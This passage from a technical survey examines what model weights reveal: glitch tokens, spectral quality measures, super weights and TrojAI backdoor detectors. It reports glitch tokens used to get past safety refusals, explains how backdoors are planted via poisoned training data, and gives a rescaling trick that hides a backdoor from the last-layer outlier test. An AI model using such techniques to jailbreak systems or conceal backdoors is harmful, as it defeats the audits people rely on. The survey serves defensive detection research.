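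Comparing GPT-NeoX with OLMo is close to a natural experiment because they share a tokenizer. EleutherAI trained the tokenizer on the same dataset as GPT-NeoX. OLMo's developers reused it but trained their model on other text, and OLMo has about eighteen times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Similarly, GPT-J has three times as many as GPT-2 XL, though both use the same vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. For GPT-J, Land and Bartolo ranked the embedding rows by norm, a method that Rumbelow and Watkins had dropped.

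Models with similar vocabulary sizes can have very different numbers of confirmed under-trained tokens. Command R+ has nearly as large a vocabulary as Gemma 2B but about a fortieth as many confirmed under-trained tokens. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet their counts differ by a factor of four, which the survey does not explain. Model size alone can't account for such gaps, since Llama 2 has slightly more confirmed under-trained tokens at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

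In Qwen1.5, 83% of the candidates failed the test. A failure rate that high almost certainly means that more faulty tokens lie just below the cutoff, so OLMo's 92% does not apply to every model.

### The embedding table of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, use the same vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens as GPT-4o and GPT-5. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-5 secret, but the gpt-oss embedding table gives some idea of which tokens might cause trouble in those models.

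About 936 rows of this table have norms clustered around 2, while the largest norms exceed 200. Nearly all the low-norm rows belong to reserved special tokens or to bytes that never occur in valid text, as one would expect from weight decay.

The long rows are harder to explain. The longest rows for English tokens belong to common words or to words typical of code and step-by-step reasoning, such as " accordingly" (norm 247) and " code" (244). The longest rows for tokens in other scripts include those for Abkhaz words and for phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, with norms of about 195 to 214. If these tokens were unused in training, weight decay should have shrunk their rows like the others, but if they were common, the models should be able to handle them, and often they can't. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a word in Malayalam.

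In a behavioural check, three GPT-5 models and two gpt-oss models were asked to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows, four times per model. All five models always recognised the name of a Chinese military-enthusiast website, while none ever recognised one of the lottery phrases. A model receives a token as a single unit and can't read the characters in it, so a correct translation suggests that the token occurred in training. Since the recognised tokens include phrases from adult websites, OpenAI's training text probably contained some of those phrases. Tokens with more search hits on the code-sharing site GitHub were recognised more often (a rank correlation of 0.45). GitHub is therefore a possible source, but strings that are common there are probably common elsewhere too.

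Critics of the weight-decay explanation object that it assumes OpenAI applied decay to the embedding table independently of the gradient, and that this table is separate from the unembedding. The tables are separate, as a calculation shows. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that the largest singular value of the unembedding in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, is 21.76. A matrix's largest singular value is at least the norm of its longest row, so the unembedding cannot contain the embedding table's row of length 247. The weights alone are not enough to confirm how decay was applied, but rows that start small and receive no updates stay short even without decay, so the short rows point to missing training in either case.

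The critics also warn that many factors affect a row's norm, and the rows with large norms support this. A row can change for reasons other than how often its token occurs, including training a backdoor that uses the token as a trigger.

Miyashita's own detector works on the unembedding and never runs the model. After a singular value decomposition $W=USV^\top$, token $v$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{WPS}(v)=\sum_k S_k\,|U_{vk}|.$$

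The score is the sum of the absolute values of the row's coordinates along the singular directions. For the toy matrix in the first section, whose singular directions are the coordinate axes, the three rows score 4 + 3 = 7, 7 and 1. Their norms are 5, 5 and 1, so the score is mostly another measure of row length.

In gpt-oss-120b, reserved tokens score about 0.63 and a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling strings about 0.87, compared with an average of 9.95. Tokens of these kinds have some of the longest rows in the embedding but some of the weakest in the unembedding, so an inspector who looked only for short embedding rows would miss them.

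Miyashita flags every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average. This rule selects 4.9% of the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, 2.2% in Gemma-2-2B and 3.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If scores were normally distributed, it would flag about 2.3% of tokens in any model, so these shares do not measure how many tokens are faulty. In Gemma, the lowest-scoring tokens are mainly single characters and control codes that look like redundant entries. Miyashita has not yet tested the detector against lists of known glitch tokens.

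### Polluted Chinese tokens

A model's vocabulary also gives evidence about its training data, even without the weights. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six experts to label every token in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. The experts judged 773 tokens, or 46.6%, to be polluted, mostly by online gambling (27.7%) and adult content (13.2%). The team trained a language model to label other vocabularies with the help of search results. The polluted share was 1.7% in BLOOM, 1.0% in Qwen and 0.2% in DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens.

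GPT-4o repeated 96% of normal Chinese tokens correctly but only 54% of the polluted ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as badly. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary and so builds the same strings from smaller tokens, repeated all of them correctly. This suggests that the tokens, rather than the subject matter, cause the failures.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much polluted text GPT-4o was trained on. BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and it tends to create more frequent tokens first, so a token's number is a rough guide to its frequency. From these numbers, they infer that pages related to one adult-film performer make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. But the numbers reflect the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, so the estimate holds for the model only if it was trained on similar text. Glitch tokens exist largely because the tokenizer's training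 text often differs from the model's.

### Later detectors and current models

Later methods have moved towards behavioural testing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, observed that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space and built a detector, GlitchHunter, that repeatedly searches for such clusters. It beat three baselines on eight open models. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that maximise the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction, using gradients to choose which token to try next. They report better accuracy than earlier methods, with fewer queries, on ten models from five families. GlitchMiner is not a static method, because computing that uncertainty requires running the model, but it does not rely on assumptions about what an untrained row looks like.

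Glitch tokens are still common in current models. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on 12% to 20% of their tokens, with Qwen3.8-27B the lowest and an older Mistral 7B the highest. The share was 14% for Gemma 4 31B and 13% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

These percentages are much higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because Tang and colleagues use a looser definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues count 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, or 11,733 if only the repetition task counts. A model may miscount the letters in a word it knows well, so many of these failures may not come from a lack of training. Llama 3.1 70B uses the same vocabulary and fails on 15,878 tokens, about 6,000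 fewer than the 8B model.

A static ranking with a 2% cutoff could find only a minority of these failures. For Qwen3.8-27B, 2% of the vocabulary is 4,966 tokens, so even a perfect ranking would find only 17% of the 29,451 that fail. Tang and colleagues did not examine the failing tokens' row norms, and it remains unclear how many have unusual rows.

Their repair method, GlitchPatch, provides better evidence about the cause. It replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks. Since only the division into tokens had changed, most of these failures depend on the particular token and not on the string.

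### What under-trained tokens can do

Garbled output is the best-documented effect, with examples ranging from the "distribute" of 2023 to GPT-5's Malayalam. People can also trigger it by accident. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, described a game about building forts. It answered correctly when the name was written as "fort awesome".

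Such errors can break programs that depend on exact copying. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and used them in questions about named entities, sentences to copy and code to complete. The repair raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%. These results come from tests built around glitch tokens, not from reports about deployed products. In four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, and repairing them changed the outcome of 7 questions out of 489. Ordinary benchmark scores will therefore hardly reveal the problem. Land and Bartolo are more concerned about agents that process text from outside, where the tokens may appear by chance or because someone put them there.

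The gpt-oss results show that weights can leak facts about secret training data, though so far only the presence of particular phrases. The estimates of quantity and source are much less certain.

Under-trained tokens can also weaken a model's safeguards. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. With the repair, the share fell to 6.1%. Since the harmful requests stayed the same, most of the difference must come from how the models handled the tokens. Largely the same team had earlier shown in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) that glitch tokens can bypass the safeguards of commercial models, and had informed nine providers.

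Some reported glitches do not come from poorly trained embedding rows. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a short prompt, "see the below" followed by a dash, that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produce what looked like other users' conversations. Tang and colleagues cite this as a current case of glitch tokens, but the prompt consists of ordinary words and punctuation that must have occurred very often in training. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* suggests that the model treats the prompt as unfinished text and continues it. Even with access to the weights, there would be no reason to expect a search for unusual embedding rows to flag any of those tokens.

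## Correlational studies: weight spectra, outlier weights and model quality

A short embedding row can indicate that a token rarely appeared in training. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, claim more broadly that the shape of a weight matrix's spectrum shows how well the whole layer was trained. Their open-source tool, WeightWatcher, scores each layer from its weights alone. The evidence for the claim is correlational. Researchers compute a measure from the weights of many models and check whether it correlates with the models' accuracy.

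### Random and trained layers

The tool works with the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the singular values of $W$. The toy matrix in the first section has two, 32 and 19, but a real layer has hundreds or thousands. The claim is about their histogram.

Training starts from random weights, and random-matrix theory predicts what the histogram looks like at that point. If $W$ has $m$ rows, $n$ columns and independent entries with variance $s^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues of $\frac1m W^\top W$ lie between

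$$s^2\left(1-\sqrt{n/m}\right)^2\quad\text{and}\quad s^2\left(1+\sqrt{n/m}\right)^2.$$

For a 784 × 512 matrix with $s^2=1$, these limits are 0.04 and 3.27. Training pushes some eigenvalues past the upper limit. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier whose first layer has this shape. None of the layer's 512 eigenvalues exceeded the upper limit before training, and about 33 did after. A single added direction produces an outlying eigenvalue only if its strength exceeds $s^2\sqrt{n/m}$, so a weak pattern can go undetected.

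In well-trained networks, the large eigenvalues usually thin out gradually, roughly as a power law:

$$\rho(\lambda)\sim\lambda^{-\alpha},\qquad \lambda_{\min}\le\lambda\le\lambda_{\max},$$

where $\rho(\lambda)$ is the density of eigenvalues near $\lambda$. A small exponent $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, in which a few directions stretch vectors far more than the rest.

### Fitting the exponent

For a given $\lambda_{\min}$, the standard maximum-likelihood estimate from the $n$ eigenvalues above it is (ignoring the upper cutoff)

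$$\hat\alpha=1+\frac{n}{\sum_i\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

With $\lambda_{\min}=1$, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an exponent of about 2.0, while 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 give about 5.0. WeightWatcher tries many values of $\lambda_{\min}$ and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data.

The estimate of $\alpha$ depends on the cutoff. Loftus used the related Hill estimator, which in its usual form omits the leading 1, and got values from 1.47 to 1.87 for one typical network by moving the cutoff. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not affect $\alpha$, but other function-preserving changes, such as folding in the normalisation gains, can change it.

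Martin and colleagues associate exponents near 2 with models that generalise well, and exponents far above 6 with layers that have learned little for their size or do not follow a power law at all. The boundaries vary between authors. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, give 2 to 4 as the healthy range, with lower values indicating overfitting and higher ones an under-trained layer. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, gives 2 to 6.

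### The survey of public models

Martin and colleagues analysed hundreds of public models, mostly for images and language. They had no access to training or test data and relied on accuracies that others had reported. They compared measures of scale, such as the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value (the spectral norm), with measures that use $\alpha$. One of these, weighted alpha, averages $\alpha\log\lambda_{\max}$ over the layers and so combines shape with scale.

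The table shows $R^2$ for four series of image classifiers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line fit accounts for. The two norm columns use logarithms averaged over layers.

| Series | Models | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Weighted alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
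| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Weighted alpha does best in the two ResNet series and the spectral norm in the other two. But three of the series have only four to six models, which differ mainly in depth, and almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would have a high $R^2$. The summary of the wider survey covers 108 models and includes only architectures in which the measure rose with test error, so its averages can't show how often the measures fail.

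The better argument for $\alpha$ comes from comparing two language models with the same number of layers, OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 small. Martin and colleagues regard GPT as poorly trained because its data were worse. Yet GPT has the smaller average log spectral norm (1.72, compared with 2.54), which is supposed to indicate a better model. Weighted alpha also wrongly ranks GPT higher, because many of its layers have abnormally small norms, which Martin and colleagues call scale collapse. Plain $\alpha$ ranks the models correctly, reaching 12 in some GPT layers and staying below about 6 in GPT-2 small.

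This is only one pair of models, and plain $\alpha$ differs little among the larger versions of GPT-2. It averages 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large one and 3.81 for the largest.

### How pooling can reverse the trend

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a more serious problem in about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. The organisers had grouped the models by depth and varied only the training settings within each group. In every group, lower $\alpha$ went with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts, but when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups for one of the competition's two tasks, the correlation reversed.

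Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The following numbers are made up to show how it arises.

| Made-up model | Layers | α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.4 | 84% |
| B | 4 | 2.8 | 82% |
| C | 4 | 3.2 | 80% |
| D | 8 | 3.6 | 94% |
| E | 8 | 4.0 | 92% |
| F | 8 | 4.4 | 90% |

At each depth, accuracy falls by two points for every 0.4 rise in $\alpha$. But across all six models, the correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy is +0.69, because the deeper models have both higher exponents and higher accuracy. An inspector who knew only the exponents would prefer C to D, although C is 14 points less accurate.

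In the competition data, the spectral norm showed the opposite pattern, behaving as theory predicts across the pooled models but contrary to theory among models of the same depth. Weighted alpha avoided this reversal in these data, but it gave a misleading result for GPT. Martin and colleagues advise caution in comparing very different architectures, and an inspector with a single downloaded model may have no similar model to compare it with.

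### A statistical explanation

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, start their explanation of the link between the spectrum and accuracy with the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the training targets given the network's learned features, averaged over all possible weights for its last layer. Good features make the targets probable under many choices of those weights.

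Computing the marginal likelihood normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume that the last layer fits the training targets exactly and uses the smallest weights that can do so. The last-layer weights then carry enough information about the features and targets, and the remaining terms are the same for all models trained on the same data. With $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ as the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for that layer, and $c$ as a constant that sets how strongly the formula penalises large weights, this leaves the free energy

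$$F=\frac{c}{2m}\sum_i\lambda_i-\frac{1}{2m}\sum_i\ln\lambda_i+\frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{c}.$$

Lower free energy should mean a better model. The value of $c$ that minimises $F$ is 1 divided by the average eigenvalue, and the formula then reduces to

$$F=\frac{1+\ln 2\pi}{2}+\frac12\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the }\lambda_i}{\text{geometric mean of the }\lambda_i}.$$

The last term is 0.017 for the toy matrix, whose eigenvalues are 32 and 19, and 0.64 for a matrix with eigenvalues 50 and 1, which have the same sum. With this choice of $c$, the free energy is lower for more even spectra, so heavier tails do not always lower it. Wilson and colleagues then model the whole spectrum with a family of heavy-tailed distributions and show that, under their assumptions, the free energy is lowest at a particular degree of heaviness and rises on either side of it.

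They tested the free energy on three sets of models. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, mostly convolutional, −0.66 for six Pythia language models, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters. Neither language-model correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a magnitude of about 0.89 with six models. Larger models in a series also tend to be more accurate, so an inspector could probably do at least as well by ranking them by size, which the configuration file gives.

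The measure did not correlate with accuracy for vision transformers or for networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units in training) before the last layer. The derivation also doesn't strictly cover language models, since they rarely fit their training data exactly.

Within single training runs, the free energy followed test error much more closely, with correlations above 0.96 for two Pythia models and above 0.92 for an image classifier. But Wilson and colleagues set $c$ using the weights from the checkpoint with the lowest test error, and finding that checkpoint requires test data. For the image classifier, setting $c$ from each checkpoint's own weights gave poor correlations.

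### Bad labels and training settings

Loftus varied one cause at a time, which a survey of public models can't do. In the first experiment, Loftus trained a small digit classifier with the same architecture and training settings each time, but replaced between 0% and 100% of the true labels with random ones. There were 21 noise levels, with three training runs at each. Loftus then predicted the test accuracy at each level from a line fitted to the other 20. The tail exponent of one middle layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.984, compared with 0.149 for the best norm-based measure.

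A likely reason is that correct labels share structure, so a network can separate ten digits with a few strong directions. To memorise random labels, it has to store something separate for each example. With fully random labels, 76% of the first layer's eigenvalues exceeded the random-matrix limit and the exponent was 3.5, compared with 6.4% and 2.1 for true labels. Both networks got over 99% of their own training labels right, so training accuracy could not have distinguished them.

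In the second experiment, Loftus used only correct labels and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay across 180 combinations. The $R^2$ of the exponent fell to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 of the plain norm of all the weights. The narrow range of accuracies, from 91.1% to 98.6%, can't fully explain this negative result, because the result was similar on a harder image dataset where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

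This seems to contradict Martin and Mahoney, who found $\alpha$ informative precisely when training settings varied. But they compared models of equal depth, while Loftus pooled three depths and four widths, so Simpson's paradox may again explain part of the failure. Loftus's explanation is that the training settings mostly change the scale of the weights, which does not affect $\alpha$.

The first result can be used to estimate the error rate in a network's training labels. Loftus calibrated a detector on image classifiers trained with known amounts of artificial noise, then applied it to networks trained on labels from human annotators. Its estimate was within 3 percentage points when the true error rate was about 9%, and within 9 points when it was about 40%. To use the detector, an inspector has to train several similar networks on data with known noise, which amounts to level 4 access.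 Loftus tested only small networks, and the most informative layer and measure differed between architectures. In a ResNet, for example, the best predictor was a measure of effective rank in the middle of the network.

### Choosing which layers to check

These correlations are good enough for deciding which layers to examine first. A layer with an exponent of 10 deserves a closer look if neighbouring layers and the same layer in related models have exponents of 3. The correlations don't justify rejecting a model, because they don't show how many such layers turn out to be harmless.

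Comparing checkpoints from one training run avoids most of the problems with pooling, because the architecture stays fixed. The Bielik developers ran WeightWatcher on each checkpoint while training their model on human preferences, and used the exponents $\alpha$ to find layers that might be over- or under-trained. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) found that $\alpha$ moved towards 2 in a small model learning modular addition after the model had fitted its training data, in the phase when generalisation improves.

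Healthy exponents do not guarantee a good model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared standard language models with versions that replace normalisation with a function that squashes activations into a fixed range. In the largest comparison, 92.2% of the altered model's layers had exponents below 6, compared with 63.6% of the standard model's, but the altered model's loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher.

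### Single weights that a model depends on

A histogram of eigenvalues does not show individual weights, a few of which can greatly affect model quality. *BERT Busters* (2021) showed this for BERT and similar early language models by disabling the normalisation weights for one coordinate in every layer. In RoBERTa, disabling the 24 weights for the most damaging coordinate raised the loss to 5.23, compared with 2.03 when those for an average coordinate were disabled.

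In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in Llama-7B, which they call a super weight, to zero. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and the model produced gibberish. Its perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

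The super weight is in the MLP output matrix of the model's third layer and connects one neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. It turns a large neuron activation into an enormous value in that coordinate, and this value persists through the later layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already found such values, some 100,000 times larger than others, and shown that they hardly depend on the input. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the enormous value, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

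To find super weights, Yu and colleagues run the model on one prompt and record the inputs and outputs of each MLP output matrix. In a layer where both have an extreme value, the super weight is the one that connects the neuron with the input spike to the coordinate with the output spike. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the spikes are mostly gone. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six. They call the method data-free because any prompt will do, but it isn't static because it requires running the model.

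Size alone does not identify these weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights at the published positions in five models, which severely degraded all five. OLMo-1B's perplexity, for example, rose from 13 to 47,951. They also zeroed the two largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. Because the two groups contain different models, this comparison can't establish whether the second group has super weights elsewhere or none at all. The Llama-7B result is more conclusive because the super weight and the larger weights that proved harmless were in the same model.

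Other signs in the weights are no more specific. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) found isolated large weights in all eight models whose individual blocks it examined. In the smallest Pythia model, the largest weight ended training at 14 times the 99th percentile. This shows only that such weights are unusually large. A low normalisation gain is not a reliable sign either. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the gain of the coordinate with the enormous value fell from 1.0 to 0.69 over training, but other large coordinates had similarly low gains.

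Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, come closer to predicting from the weights. They approximate parts of the network by matrices and find that the leading singular direction predicts when a token's vector will suddenly become very long. However, this direction describes a layer and does not identify a single weight.

For models on the published list, an inspector can skip the forward pass, look up the super weight's position and check that the value is intact. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and Llama 2 that Yu and colleagues checked have their super weights in the same positions as the base models, so the same lookup works for them. This check is of limited use for safety, because a model that has lost its super weight produces gibberish on almost any prompt. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outliers to the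 softmax in attention, where they help the model adjust how much attention it pays to different tokens, so their presence is not a fault.

### Honesty, refusal and privacy

No published study seems to have tested whether spectral exponents, norms or outlier weights predict a model's honesty, its refusal of harmful requests or any similar behaviour. There is little reason to expect them to, because the theory concerns how well a layer has learned from its data, and a model can learn to deceive as thoroughly as it learns anything else. Even *DETONATE* (2025), which trains image generators on human preferences to align them, uses weighted alpha only to judge overfitting.

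The nearest result concerns privacy. Preen and Smith tested whether the spectrum indicates how easily an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. They trained small ReLU networks on images and tabular data, then used a strong attack that requires training 64 additional networks for comparison. The attack was more successful overall on networks with a higher stable rank, the measure of how evenly a matrix's stretching is spread across directions. Stable rank was more strongly associated with the attack's success than was the gap between training and test accuracy, which auditors often use in place of an attack because it takes less compute. The networks differed in depth, width and training settings, so the pooling problem could affect this result too, and it has not been tested on language models.

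## Benchmarks with planted backdoors: classifying whole models

Nobody knows which models in public repositories contain backdoors, so a survey of released models can't show how many backdoors a detector misses. In a benchmark, the organisers plant the backdoors themselves, so they know which models contain one. The largest such benchmark is TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, started in 2020 and extended in 2022.

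### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own task and set of clean and backdoored models. In the first rounds, the models classified traffic signs, and the trigger was a coloured polygon or a colour filter over the whole picture. In later rounds, the trigger could be a phrase in a passage of text. For one round, the organisers trained simulated agents to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The trigger, a change in the numbers describing the agent's surroundings, made backdoored agents head for the lava.

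The organisers usually planted a backdoor by adding the trigger to part of the training data and changing the labels to match the planted behaviour. Some polygon triggers worked only on one class of sign or in one position. For these, the organisers also put the polygon on other signs and kept the correct labels, so that the model could not learn to respond to the polygon alone.

According to Reese and colleagues, each round had up to three sets of models. The organisers published the training set with its labels. Research teams used it to build detectors, which they submitted as finished software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the detectors on a hidden test set, using machines without network access. A team could submit about twice a day, so it could tune a detector to the hidden models using only the scores. The organisers kept a third set, the holdout,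 to check for this.

Hidden test sets prevent a common error in machine learning, reporting a detector's performance on the same models used to build it. But in most rounds, the hidden models came from the same production process as the published ones and about half had backdoors, neither of which is true of unfamiliar models that people download.

### A row of the last layer that stands out

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) describes a test for image classifiers that requires only the last layer and no labelled models. The layer's matrix $W$ has one row for each class. The score of class $i$ is $W_i\cdot z$, where $W_i$ is the row for that class and $z$ is the vector of features the earlier layers compute from the image. The test assumes that the features are never negative, which is true if they come from ReLU units.

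Training updates these rows by the same rule as the unembedding rows of a language model, with classes in place of tokens. It therefore adds positive multiples of the features of stop signs to the "stop sign" row and subtracts positive multiples of the features of all other signs.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify any sign with a certain sticker as "speed limit". The attacker adds pictures of all kinds of signs with the sticker to the training data and labels them all "speed limit". Each picture has the features $z+\Delta$, where $z$ comes from the original sign and $\Delta$ is the change that the sticker causes. Most of the sign is still visible, so much of $z$ remains. Training therefore adds positive multiples of the features of every class to the "speed limit" row. Features are never negative, so the row's average weight rises.

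To find such a row, Fields and colleagues calculate the average weight of each row and apply Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. With the $C$ averages sorted from $\bar w_{(1)}$, the smallest, to $\bar w_{(C)}$, the largest,

$$Q=\frac{\bar w_{(C)}-\bar w_{(C-1)}}{\bar w_{(C)}-\bar w_{(1)}}.$$

For example, suppose the averages in a model with eight classes are −0.010, −0.008, −0.006, −0.005, −0.003, −0.002, 0.000 and 0.020. The gap at the top is 0.020 and the whole range is 0.030, so $Q\approx0.67$. This is above 0.468, the published threshold for eight values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the model, and the last class is the likely target. If the largest average were 0.003, $Q$ would be about 0.23 and the test would not flag the model.

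Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from an early TrojAI round. For polygon triggers, the test missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. For colour filters, at a false-positive rate of 9%, the miss rate is 2% in the paper's text but 16% in its table. The table's figure is more plausible, because Fields and colleagues also note that more of the models with filter triggers had low scores.

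The test also missed a backdoored age classifier. The attack raised the average of the target row and lowered the others, but the target row had started so low that it still didn't stand out. An inspector with a clean version of the model could have noticed the change by comparing the two.

The argument covers only triggers that work on every class. If a sticker triggers the backdoor only on stop signs, the target row gains the features of just one additional class. The argument also does not apply to most language models. Their final vectors have negative coordinates, so adding multiples of such a vector to a row need not raise the row's average, and a backdoor that changes the content of whole answers has no single target token.

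Fields and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method. They added a penalty to the training loss for any gap between the target row's average and the overall average. This hid the outlier, but accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%, and many weights in the target row bunched together at a small negative value. They conclude that evading detection lowers the model's accuracy and leaves a new trace in its weights.

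But an attacker can avoid the loss of accuracy by rescaling ReLU units, which leaves the model's function unchanged. For example, with three classes and two features, the target's row of $W$ might be (6, 0) and the other rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). The row averages are 3, 1 and 0.5, so $Q=0.8$. If the attacker triples the first feature in the previous layer and divides the first column of $W$ by three, every score stays the same. The rows become (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.33, 0), so the two largest averages are equal and $Q$ is zero. Factors that make $Q$ zero exist whenever another class has a larger weight than the target on at least one feature. The results above therefore apply to attackers who made no attempt to hide the outlier.

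### Weight statistics and a random forest

Most other weight-based detectors in TrojAI learned from labelled models which patterns go with a backdoor. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why simple intuitions are not enough. In the image-classification round of September 2022, the average Frobenius norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that classifying by them was no better than guessing, although one might expect backdoored models to have larger norms because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. But a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, classified 64% of held-out models correctly when it had the norm of each tensor separately. Huster and colleagues have no good explanation for why the norms contain this information about backdoors.

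A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, which included Michael Mahoney of the WeightWatcher studies, built a detector from a longer list of statistics. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, the team calculated the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness, several norms, stable rank, entropy and largest singular values of the weights. It then trained a random forest or a similar classifier on these statistics. The table gives the AUC of this detector and of the linear classifier described below. The last column gives the best competing result in the comparison by Huster and colleagues, regardless of method.

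| Round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection I | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection, changed triggers | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated agents I | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Simulated agents II | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
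| 17 | Malware detection II | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection III | 0.72 | – | – |

Besides AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks models, TrojAI calculated cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower cross-entropy is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69 when half the models have backdoors. The statistics pipeline scored 0.97 on the third malware round, so its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though its ranking was somewhat informative. In round 16, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than a constant 50%. To judge a single model, an inspector needs a probability or a threshold, which a good ranking alone does not provide.

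Results also depend heavily on the choice of statistics. On the first malware round, whose models check PDF files, a team at the research institute SRI got an AUC of 0.67 from histograms of weights and eigenvalues, compared with 0.99 for the longer list above. A network that SRI designed to read the raw weights and ignore the order of the neurons reached 0.80. The models in this round were tiny, at under 0.2 megabytes each. For ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, SRI's network already needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics processor has.

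### A linear classifier on individual weights

Huster and colleagues use the individual weights and ask whether one weighted sum can separate clean from backdoored models. They write all the weights of a model as one long vector $x$ and fit a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\cdot x+b)}},$$

where $a$ has one coefficient for each weight in $x$. The models must share an architecture, so a round with three architectures needs three classifiers.

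When all the models are fine-tuned from one base, Huster and colleagues first subtract the base's weights. They also divide each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction made the classifier more reliable, raising the AUC on question answering from 0.90 to 0.97, even though, as they point out, subtracting the same vector from every model can't make two groups linearly separable if they weren't before.

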